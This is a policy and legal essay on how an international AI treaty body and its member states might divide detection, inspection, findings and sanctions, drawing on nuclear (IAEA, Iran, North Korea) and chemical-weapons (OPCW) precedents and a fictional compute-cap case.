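# Who investigates, who punishes: dividing enforcement powers between an international AI body and its member states

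## The steps of enforcement and who can lawfully take them

Governments can set common rules for advanced artificial intelligence in a treaty, which binds the states that accept it, known as its parties. The parties can also create an international body to run the treaty, with only the powers that states give it. Such a body usually has a secretariat of permanent staff, including inspectors and analysts, and a governing council of states that directs the staff and votes on whether a party has broken the rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which states founded in 1957 to promote civil nuclear power and limit its military use, follows this pattern.

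As of December 2026, no worldwide AI body appears to have the power to inspect or sanction, but many people have proposed one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the usual reasons in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which are that advanced systems could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build and that people could lose control of the systems. Jianyun Huang, a law researcher, argues for a treaty-based organisation in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) on the grounds that AI crosses borders too easily for any one state to regulate it, and that purely technical organisations "can recommend but cannot compel".

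However, a treaty does not automatically provide the means to compel compliance. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five security arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sensitive exports, and found that many international bodies have no direct means of enforcement. They left AI planners to decide what a new body should do itself and what it should leave to the UN Security Council or to individual states.

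Many of the proposed rules concern training, the long computation that produces an AI model. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and that many chips are easier to find than code or data. A treaty can therefore set a compute threshold, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). Depending on the treaty, a developer must report any training run above the threshold, accept monitoring of it, or not start it.

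### Eight steps from suspicion to punishment

A real case may skip some of these steps or take them out of order.

1. Detection: someone notices a sign of a breach, such as a whistleblower's report or a power bill that does not fit the declared work.
2. Inspection: people with legal authority to enter a site examine the machines and question the staff. In a challenge inspection they arrive at short notice at a suspected site, usually because another party asked them to.
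3. Evidence preservation: investigators secure records, logs, samples and testimony, and write down who handles them, so that a court can rely on them later.
4. Finding: an international body formally states that a breach occurred or that a named actor was responsible.
5. Referral: the body passes its finding or evidence to an authority that can act on it, such as the Security Council or a national prosecutor.
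6. Sanctions on a state: other governments restrict trade, freeze assets or suspend the offender's rights as a member.
7. Penalties on a company or person: a regulator imposes a fine or decertifies a product, which means withdrawing the formal statement that it meets a standard. A government may also impose a travel ban and refuse to let a named person in.
8. Prosecution: a prosecutor brings criminal charges before a court.

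Research on AI treaties has concentrated on detection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of ways to catch covert violations, excludes enforcement from its scope. Baker and colleagues touch on enforcement but focus mostly on detection, and they distinguish four ways to cheat. A developer could lie about a declared run, describe a run honestly and hope that nobody notices it lacks approval, conduct an undeclared run in a data centre that inspectors know about, or use a data centre unknown to them.

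Baker and colleagues set six kinds of check against all this: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The checks that depend on people could begin fairly soon. The hardware checks will probably remain beatable until engineers solve many open problems.

Even a good detector produces ambiguous signals. A jump in power use, for example, might mean a hidden training run or a cooling fault. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses to such signals, from a request for clarification, through a focused investigation and more intrusive checks, to a temporary pause of the computers or a partial penalty. They also point out that a treaty can make refusal to cooperate itself a breach. This helps a lot because inspectors then don't have to prove what happened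 at a site they weren't allowed to enter.

Evidence that satisfies a committee of governments may still be useless in court. Diplomats can vote on the basis of a satellite image and an intelligence briefing, but a prosecutor will want the logs, a witness who can explain them, and a record of who has held the drive since it was seized. If inspectors copy files carelessly, the governing council may still reach its finding while the criminal case fails. Preserving evidence should therefore be a separate step, and it has to happen early because an operator can wipe logs long before any council meets.

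Usually, one body finds a violation and another punishes it. In the draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for instance, a council of states decides whether a party broke the rules and may then "call for sanctions", which somebody else has to impose.

### A guilty company or a guilty state

States sign treaties, but private companies own many of the computers and do much of the AI training. Harro van Asselt, a professor of climate law, notes in *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) that international law is still addressed mainly to states. A treaty limit normally binds a company through implementing legislation, which is national law that turns the treaty duty into rules, offences and penalties for people and firms.

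One training run can therefore involve two separate breaches. The company breaks national law by exceeding the limit. The state breaks the treaty if it directed the company to exceed the limit, because the company's conduct then counts as the state's own. The state also breaks the treaty if it neglected a duty to prevent or punish the run. This distinction long predates AI. A United Nations record of an early draft article on state responsibility states that a private person's conduct is not an act of the state, but an omission by officials who ought to have prevented or punished it can be.

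The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, reasoned in a similar way about greenhouse gases in July 2025. As van Asselt explains, the judges saw no need to treat private emissions as the state's emissions, since a failure to regulate the emitters is itself the state's conduct. It is uncertain how far this reasoning applies to AI, because the climate opinion drew on the Paris Agreement and on a customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm, and there is no comparable worldwide treaty on AI.

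The right remedy depends on who was behind a breach, so investigators need to establish that as well as what happened. A fine on the company has little effect if the government ordered the run and secretly refunds the money. Trade sanctions on the whole country punish everyone who lives there and a government that may have known nothing. Baker and colleagues propose using reporting duties to find out who was responsible. A cloud provider or host government should normally notice a violation on its own premises or territory sooner than a foreign inspector would. Investigators would suspect whichever party it reports, or the provider or government itself if it stays silent.

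### Conferred and implied powers

International bodies seldom coerce anyone, largely because they have fewer legal powers than states. A state has all the rights and duties that international law recognises, while an international organisation has only those its founders gave it (conferred powers) and some unwritten ones that follow from its tasks (implied powers).

The leading authority on implied powers is the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). After several UN agents were harmed on mission, the General Assembly asked whether the UN could bring a claim against the state responsible. The UN Charter did not mention this power, but the Court held that the UN had it, because the organisation must have the powers that are "essential to the performance of its duties". Agents cannot work independently in dangerous places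 if they must rely on their own governments for protection, and the UN could hardly function if each claim required joint action by fifty-eight foreign ministries. The Court held unanimously that the UN could claim for damage to itself, and by eleven votes to four that it could claim for damage to the victim.

The power they implied was modest. It let the UN protest, ask for an inquiry, negotiate, and go to a tribunal if the states concerned had consented to that, but it did not let the UN seize anything.

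Nearly fifty years later the International Court of Justice (1996) showed that implied powers have limits. The World Health Organization had asked it whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful. The judges declined to answer because the question lay outside the organisation's functions. The organisation could deal with the health effects of a nuclear weapon, but those effects would be the same whether or not the use was legal. The judges called the underlying rule the "principle of speciality" and added that a properly conducted majority vote cannot validate an act that exceeds an organisation's powers. An AI body with a mandate for safety standards, for example, could not vote itself a power to punish.

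The clearest ruling on enforcement came from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the Security Council created in 1993 under the chapter of the UN Charter that allows the Council to bind every member state. Few international bodies have had a stronger legal footing. Yet when Croatia challenged an order to hand over documents in the Blaškić case, the tribunal's appeal judges held in 1997 that they could not threaten a state with a penalty. They reasoned that a power to enforce against states was not inherent in a court's functions, and that the drafters would have written it down had they wanted it. The tribunal also had no police, so it needed governments to collect evidence, summon witnesses and arrest suspects.

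The judges did find two powers that the tribunal's founding statute did not spell out. They could make a formal finding that a state had failed to cooperate and report that finding to the Security Council. By then the tribunal's president had made five such reports, and the Council had usually responded with a statement addressed to the offending state.

Judges may be willing to imply a power to make findings and referrals in an AI treaty, but a power to impose sanctions needs express words. They might not imply even the power to make findings, because the Yugoslav tribunal had that power by virtue of being a court, and a secretariat of engineers is not a court. Careful drafters would therefore write into the treaty every step they want the AI body to take.

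### Police power and borders

State territory sets a separate limit on enforcement. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* hit the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, sinking it and killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds. France protested that Turkey had no right to try a Frenchman for something he did aboard a French ship.

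The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, ruled for Turkey in 1927. It reasoned that a state may not "exercise its power in any form" on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. On its own territory, however, a state may apply its laws and use its courts for acts committed abroad, unless some rule forbids it. France had argued that Turkey must point to a rule allowing the trial, but the court required France to point to a rule forbidding it.

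The Turkish authorities asked Demons to come ashore in a Turkish port to give evidence, and arrested him after questioning him. If the *Lotus* had turned round for Marseille, Turkey could still have had a law against what he did, but its officers could not lawfully have gone to France to arrest him.

The judges noted that states had spent years drafting conventions to limit the freedom to legislate about acts abroad, so a modern lawyer would check for a specific treaty before relying on that freedom. The ban on sending police into another state matters most for AI enforcement. Inspectors from an international body face the same restriction and need the host state's consent to enter a data centre, given either in a treaty or at the time of the visit.

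### When punishment deters

Whoever takes the steps, they deter a cheat only if enough of them work. A simple condition captures this:

d × f × a × P > G

Here d is the chance that someone detects the breach, f is the chance that detection leads to a finding, and a is the chance that states act on the finding. P is the size of the penalty and G is the gain from cheating, in the same units. The left side is the penalty a cheat should expect on average. All the numbers in this table are invented.

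| Invented situation | d | f | a | P | Expected penalty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step works fairly well | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 336 | 100 |
| States rarely act on findings | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 28 | 100 |
| States rarely act, but inspectors are perfect | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 | 100 |
| States act, but one way of cheating is hard to spot | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 84 | 100 |

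Cheating has an expected loss only in the top row and an expected gain in all the others. Even with perfect inspectors, cheating would remain worthwhile if states acted on only one finding in twenty, because the chance of punishment could not exceed 5%. At the top row's detection and finding rates, states would have to act on about 18% of findings for cheating to break even.

The bottom row uses Baker and colleagues' point that a cheat picks the method inspectors are least likely to catch. The overall chance of detection is therefore roughly the chance of detecting that method. Excellent monitoring of known data centres adds little if nobody is looking for hidden ones.

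There are good reasons to expect *a* to be low. Baker and colleagues observe that export controls and sanctions hurt the states that impose them, so they would like the threat to be strong enough that nobody has to carry it out. If a treaty leaves punishment to an outside body, that body may deadlock, as Wasil and colleagues illustrate with Syria's chemical weapons. The value of *a* also depends on who is cheating, since a small state without allies is more likely to be punished than a permanent member of the Security Council.

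The formula leaves out time. If inspectors stop a training run halfway, they reduce the gain as well as imposing a cost, and this may matter more than any later fine. The formula also assumes the cheat can put a number on G. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* plans for governments that spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on evading checks. A government that expects a decisive military lead from one training run may not care much about P, so enforcement would have to mean stopping the run.

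### A fictional case: one company, three states

This example and its numbers are invented. States A, B and C have accepted a treaty that caps training runs at 10^25 FLOP, and A and B have written the cap into national law. A company headquartered in A rents 5,000 chips in a data centre in B. A manufacturer in C exported the chips to B under a licence that forbids their use in runs above the cap. Each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and the company runs them for 90 days. The total is about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 50% above the cap. The authorities know about the data centre, but nobody has declared the run.

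Under the general rules above, before anyone adds special treaty powers, the three states stand as follows.

| State | What it could do alone | Where its power stops |
|---|---|---|
| A, home of the company | Apply its own law to the company's conduct abroad, demand records kept in A, fine the company, prosecute directors who are in A | It cannot enter the data centre in B |
| B, host of the data centre | Enter the site, seize servers and logs, cut the power, fine the operator, arrest staff who are there | It cannot reach directors, money or documents in A |
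| C, source of the chips | Refuse further exports, penalise an exporter in C that broke its licence, bar the company's directors from entering C | It cannot inspect or recover chips that are already in B |

B has by far the most useful powers because the machines are there. A company planning such a run would therefore look for a host with few inspectors or a friendly government. If B had never passed a law to carry out the treaty, its police might have no offence to investigate, and B would answer to the other parties for failing to pass one.

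C might also be able to disable the chips remotely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes chips that need a licence to keep working, so that an authority could revoke the licence or make the chips shut themselves down. The 1927 judgment concerned a steamship, so it does not directly settle whether C would be exercising power on B's territory by switching off machines there. Declining to renew a licence looks much like declining to sell spare parts, which C may do at home, while sending a shutdown command to a computer in B looks more like acting on B's territory. A treaty could settle the matter by giving B's consent in advance. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any use of such a switch.

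Some things are beyond all three states as long as each acts alone:

- None can count on collecting the whole body of evidence. The logs are in B, the company's contracts and emails are in A, and the sales records are in C.
- None can issue a finding that the other two must accept. If A accuses B of hiding the run, B can reply that A is shielding its own company.
- None can force another to open a site, hand over a suspect or change its law.
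- None can keep the company from renting chips in a fourth state next year.

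## Nuclear inspection since 1957: the agency reports, the Security Council punishes

States have divided nuclear enforcement for almost seventy years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what they do with uranium and plutonium, and it can declare that one of them has broken the rules. It leaves nearly all punishment to the Security Council and individual governments.

Under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the staff. The Director General must pass the report to the Board of Governors, the agency's governing council of 35 member states. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to remedy it at once and reports it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board can make this finding by a simple majority of those present and voting, and no country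 has a veto.

On its own, Article XII covers only projects that the agency supplies and arrangements where states ask for its checks. Most inspections today take place under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Its parties without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and to accept safeguards, the agency's checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Each signs its own safeguards agreement based on a standard text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

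### From a measurement to a vote

The standard agreement, INFCIRC/153, gives inspectors much weaker powers than the Statute does. Under the Statute, inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data and to any person" they need to account for the material. Under the standard agreement, inspectors on routine visits may go only to agreed "strategic points" and see the accounting records. The state can reject individual inspectors, and the agreement limits the amount of routine inspection. A processing plant that handles 400 kg of plutonium a year, for example, has a ceiling of 600 person-days.

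The inspectors work rather like auditors. They treat a plant as one or more areas and draw up a balance for each:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of nuclear material, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should hold 110 kg, but the inspectors measure 108 kg. Measurement error could explain the missing 2 kg if the measurements are accurate to within 3 kg, but not if they are accurate to within half a kilogram. The agency must therefore state both the missing amount and the limits of accuracy.

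Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the Board can report a state without proving that anyone built a weapon. It need only find that the agency "is not able to verify" that no diversion took place, so a state cannot avoid a finding by refusing inspectors access. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, but the state cannot take the finding to arbitration, as it can most other disputes about the agreement.

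The governments on the IAEA's Board still decide whether a violation counts as non-compliance. Under the Statute the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council, but under paragraph 19 of the model safeguards agreement it only "may", and the Board has used this discretion. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. The small quantities and South Korea's cooperation were reasonable grounds for leniency, but South Korea was also an ally of several governments on the Board.

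The agency also cannot easily help a prosecutor. INFCIRC/153 forbids it to pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person, apart from what the Board and certain staff need to know. This secrecy helps persuade governments and companies to let inspectors in, but it also means that the process ends with diplomats and has no step for sending the file to a court.

### The penalties the agency controls

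The agency can impose three penalties itself:

- The Board can reduce or suspend assistance from the agency or from a member state.
- The Board can call for the return of materials and equipment that the state has received.
- The General Conference, where all members sit, can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. This takes a recommendation from the Board and a two-thirds majority.

These penalties made more sense in 1957 than they do now. The Statute's drafters expected the agency to become a large supplier of nuclear fuel, so a country that cheated would risk losing the fuel for its power stations. Instead, countries mostly bought fuel and reactors from one another, and the agency could withdraw only its fairly small technical aid programmes.

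Harsher penalties are left to the Security Council and national governments. The Council can order trade restrictions, asset freezes and travel bans, and Wasil and colleagues point out that each government then has to carry them out under its own law.

### Iraq and North Korea: looking for what nobody declared

Before 1991, inspectors regularly checked the declared uranium at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre. Iraqi scientists were working on a secret enrichment programme in other buildings on the same site, but the accounts still balanced because they did not include the secret material.

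The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programmes and gave inspectors far stronger rights than any safeguards agreement did. They could go to undeclared sites, take custody of material and destroy equipment. In June, inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from a site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. On 18 July the Board found Iraq in non-compliance, its first such finding against any state. In September, Iraqi forces held another team in a car park for four days after it found documents on the weapons programme and refused to hand them over.

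The inspectors kept their evidence because the Council, which had just authorised a war against Iraq, backed them. An AI inspectorate should not count on similar support. The Iraqi case also changed the agency's ordinary practice. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that inspectors could demand a special inspection at an undeclared location, and it required states to report new plants earlier, at the design stage. The agency also began to use more intelligence from other governments.

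INFCIRC/153 already allowed special inspections when the state's information and routine visits were not enough, but access to additional places needs the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the Board can declare the action "essential and urgent" and call on the state to comply without waiting for arbitration. The state then has a clear legal duty to comply, but the Board cannot force it to grant access.

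North Korea tested this power almost immediately. Its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The agency analysed samples and concluded that there had been several operations, so there was probably more plutonium than North Korea had declared. On 9 February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. North Korea called them military sites and refused. The Board looked at American satellite photographs and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT.

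On 1 April the Board voted 28 to 2, with 4 abstentions, to find North Korea in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. In May the Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to ask North Korea to reconsider, but it imposed no penalty. In June 1994 the Board used one of its own powers and suspended all non-medical assistance. North Korea left the agency three days later.

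The agency's investigation was excellent. It used a few samples to expose a false declaration and identified the two sites that might settle the matter, but it never got its special inspection. North Korea paused its withdrawal from the treaty, resumed it in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds that other states have never universally recognised the withdrawal. The Security Council imposed its first nuclear sanctions on North Korea only after the bomb test.

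According to a safeguards overview published by Iran Watch, the agency could strengthen some of its checks under existing agreements but needed new legal authority for others. In May 1997 its Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can sign in addition to its existing agreement. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit undeclared buildings on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there, and take swabs for traces of uranium.

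The Additional Protocol made violations easier to detect but did not change what happens after one is found. It binds only states that choose to join. More than 140 have joined, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that voluntary membership lets the most worrying states decline the most intrusive inspections.

### Iran from 2002 to late 2026

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed nuclear sites that Iran had not declared, and inspectors later confirmed years of secret work. Iran signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 and applied it voluntarily while Britain, France and Germany negotiated. The talks broke down in 2005. That September the Board found Iran in non-compliance, and in February 2006 it reported Iran to the Security Council. In response, Iran stopped applying the protocol.

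The Council first ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. When Iran carried on, the Council imposed sanctions in December 2006 and tightened them three times by 2010. These are the votes that mattered most, then and since:

| Date | Body and question | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Board: find Iran in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Board: report Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
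| 12 June 2025 | Board: find Iran in non-compliance again | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 19 September 2025 | Security Council: keep UN sanctions lifted | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 20 November 2025 | Board: demand information and access | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 9 September 2026 | Board: report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |
| 17 September 2026 | Security Council: renew the sanctions experts' mandate | 11 | 2 (vetoes) | 2 |

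In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted more inspection and limits on enrichment, and the Council lifted its sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran then exceeded the limits step by step, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol for a second time.

The Board's finding of June 2025 concerned uranium traces that inspectors had detected at undeclared sites and that Iran had not explained. Western officials suspect that the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Iran says its nuclear programme is entirely peaceful.

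Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the day after the vote, as Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) recounts, and the United States joined later that month. Israel had been preparing for longer than a day, so the vote can hardly have caused the attack. Still, the first severe consequence after the finding came from two air forces acting without Security Council authority. Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran's reason, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), was that the agency had failed to condemn the attacks.

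The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal foresaw that Russia or China might protect Iran, so they made sure that a veto could not block the return of UN sanctions. Any state in the deal could notify the Security Council of a serious breach. The old sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes, too few to pass even without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a delay also failed, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

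Russia and China never accepted this, arguing that the European notice was invalid. Russia also maintains that the whole arrangement expired in October 2025. The dispute has practical effects because UN sanctions work only as far as governments apply them.

Inspectors remained shut out of the bombed sites. A new war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities. In June the Board demanded access and an account of the enriched uranium but did not refer Iran to the Security Council, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). The Board referred Iran on 9 September, fifteen months after the finding. Russia, China and Niger voted against the referral, and one member could not vote because it was behind on its dues.

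Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes Iran's ambassador as saying that safe access to the sites is "materially impossible" after the strikes. An inspectorate does look compromised when it demands entry to sites on behalf of a board whose members bombed them. The United States and its European partners reply that the agency sees no technical obstacle and that its inspectors have long been ready to return. Much of this argument does not matter under Paragraph 19, because the Board needs only to find that the agency cannot verify what happened to the material, and nobody disputes that inspectors have not seen it.

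Eight days after the referral, Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitors the sanctions. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that eleven members voted in favour. The veto left the sanctions in place but removed the experts responsible for telling the Council who was breaking them. When the Council discussed the referral on 27 October, Director General Rafael Grossi asked Iran for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026), while Russia disputed that the meeting was lawful.

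In mid-November Iran told the agency that monitoring talks could not proceed under military threat, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The Board met again on 19 November. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors had visited only one place in Iran in the previous quarter, the undamaged Bushehr power station. Before the 2025 strikes Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough, Grossi has estimated, for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. The agency has been unable to verify where that uranium is for nearly a year and a half.

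### How much of this carries over to AI

Baker and colleagues separate verification from enforcement in their AI proposals and cite the IAEA as a precedent. Some of the AI treaties drafted in 2025 also borrow from it. The nuclear record partly supports this separation. Engineers with no power to punish still caught North Korea in a false declaration and found traces that Iran could not explain away. A state that disliked the conclusion could vote against it on the IAEA's Board but not veto it, and Russia and China lost every Board vote on Iran in 2025 and 2026.

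Leaving punishment to the Security Council only partly protects inspectors' access. North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2006 and 2025 reduced access after the agency's Board acted against them. In 2025, the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites was also a large part of the reason. An agency that depends on a country's consent risks losing access when it reports something serious. An international AI body could reduce this risk with monitoring equipment that keeps working during a dispute, but a government that controls the building can usually disconnect it.

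Punishment has been much less dependable than detection. Excluding Iraq, which was already under UN sanctions in 1991, the Board has taken four disputes with resisting states to the Council: North Korea (reported in 1993 and again in 2003), Iran in 2006, Syria in 2011 and Iran again in 2026. Only the 2006 report has led the Council to impose new sanctions. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, but one in four would be a low value for *a*, the deterrence formula's term for the chance that states act on a finding.

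Even in the successful case, Iran, more than four years passed between the exposure of its sites and the first UN sanctions. An enrichment programme takes years to build, so a late penalty can still do some good. But a 90-day AI training run would have ended long before then, and the developer would already have the model.

The reversed veto of 2015 is probably the most useful device for an AI treaty to copy. It brought sanctions back within thirty days over the objections of two permanent members. However, those members had to agree to it in advance, and it could not make them apply the sanctions afterwards. An AI treaty would also need them to accept the device for sanctions against themselves, which they might not do even though they accepted it for Iran.

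The comparison with nuclear inspection has a serious weakness, because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, can both veto Security Council action. The NPT recognises the Council's five permanent members as nuclear-weapon states and does not require them to accept the full inspections it imposes on other members, so the IAEA spends most of its effort on countries without a veto. An AI body that followed the IAEA's procedure could report the United States or China to the Council, but either country could block the Council's response.

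*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* is more optimistic. It concedes that enforcement has been weak against states such as North Korea, but calls the nuclear system the most successful model available because most countries have complied or come under pressure to comply. This is a fair assessment of ordinary cases. Most governments never wanted a bomb badly enough to give up trade and reactors for it, and regular inspection reassured them that their neighbours were not building one. An AI treaty would get the same benefit only if most governments could do without the most powerful systems.

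The physical comparison is weaker still. The material balance works because removing 2 kg of uranium from a store leaves 2 kg less in it. A thief who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system, leaves the original unchanged, so no stocktaking would show a loss. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the related point that the release of model weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

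Advanced chips are easier to count, so Baker and colleagues propose to account for all large-scale use of computing power. They expect that inspectors could do this less intrusively than they can account for other resources. Inspectors could even check a chip registry with the same arithmetic they use for a uranium store. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at a border will not find smuggled ones. Inspectors also need to know what the chips computed, which a correct count doesn't show, because a permitted run and a forbidden one can use the same machines.

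Nuclear work also leaves longer-lasting evidence than AI training does. Inspectors found the uranium traces in Iran more than fifteen years after the suspected programme ended, even though Iran had cleaned or demolished some of the sites. The heat from a training run disperses, and the operator can delete the logs.

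## Chemical weapons and the International Criminal Court since the 1990s: states prosecute first

Nuclear safeguards bind governments, so the IAEA can do little to an engineer who secretly enriches uranium. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, also reaches individuals. It bans chemical weapons outright and divides enforcement between an international secretariat, which carries out inspections, and the parties, which must each make violations a crime under their own law.

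The secretariat belongs to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Wasil and colleagues note that the OPCW's founders modelled it on the IAEA. The founders gave it a governing council of 41 states but no prosecutor.

### A crime in every country, on paper

*Article VII National Implementation Measures*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the duty to pass criminal laws. Each party to the treaty must make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do anything the treaty forbids states to do. It must also apply these laws to its citizens abroad and give other parties legal assistance. However, Article VII does not oblige a party to put any particular suspect on trial.

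The rule on conduct abroad covers only "natural persons", meaning human beings, so a party need not punish one of its companies for what the company does in another country. This gap would matter more for AI than for chemical weapons, because AI companies often rent foreign data centres, while few firms would want to build a nerve gas plant overseas.

Many parties have been slow to pass the laws. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) checks for seven basic measures, including penalties, controls on dangerous chemicals and coverage of crimes abroad. By 31 July 2025, 130 of the 193 parties had laws covering all seven, 36 covered some, and 27 had reported no legislation. OPCW (2021) counted 118 parties with all seven, so the total has grown by about three a year. At that pace, the remaining 63 would need another two decades.

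Even these figures may overstate compliance, because they rely on governments' own reports. If a government doesn't reply, the OPCW generally keeps that government's previous entry, and only 9 of the 27 countries without reported laws replied in 2025. By contrast, 192 parties have named an office to deal with the OPCW, which is much easier than passing a criminal law.

If an AI treaty had the same record, a third of its parties would still lack complete laws decades after it took effect, and a company looking for a lenient host country would have many to choose from.

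### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

OPCW inspectors routinely visit declared chemical plants, but they can open an investigation into a suspected violation only if a state party asks. The Director-General repeated this rule in the October statement to the council (OPCW, 2025).

The strongest measure a party can request is a challenge inspection. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, it can demand one at any place under another party's control, declared or not, and the other party must permit it. The accuser sends its request to the Director-General and the governing council at the same time, naming the site, the rule it thinks the other state has broken, and its reasons. The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour and picks a team that includes no nationals of either country.

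The council can stop the inspection within twelve hours if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If the council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. The reversed veto in the 2015 Iran deal worked similarly.

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* contains the timetable. These are the latest permitted times for an undeclared site whose boundary is in dispute, counted from the team's arrival in the country:

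| Hour | What must have happened by then |
|---|---|
| −12 | The Director-General has told the accused state which site the team will inspect |
| 0 | The team has reached the airport or border crossing |
| 12 | The state has begun recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 | The state has taken the team to the edge of the site |
| 108 | The state has let the team in |
| 192 | The team has finished, unless the state agrees to more time |

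The inspection itself can last 84 hours. For the simplest kind of site, the whole process is finished by hour 111, according to a timeline in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006), a guide from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

Most of the possible delay comes from arguing over the boundary. If the state rejects the boundary in the request, it must propose another that contains the whole requested area. The two sides can then negotiate at the site for up to 72 hours, and if they don't agree, the state's boundary stands. Meanwhile the inspectors may photograph the exits, check departing lorries, and take air and soil samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary. They may not search people or private cars leaving the site.

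Once inside, the inspectors work under "managed access". The state can cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and limit laboratory tests to checking whether banned chemicals are present. It must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. The inspectors' final report describes what they found and how well the state cooperated. The council decides whether the state broke the rules and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, the council may consider making it pay some of the inspection's cost.

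This timetable would be far too slow for a data centre, where an operator could easily wipe the logs within 108 hours. Inspectors at the gate can stop a lorry, but they can't stop someone from sending a model over a network or carrying it out on a drive. The inspected state may even log off its computers as a precaution. An AI treaty could copy the twelve-hour vote, but recording equipment would need to be in place before the request arrives.

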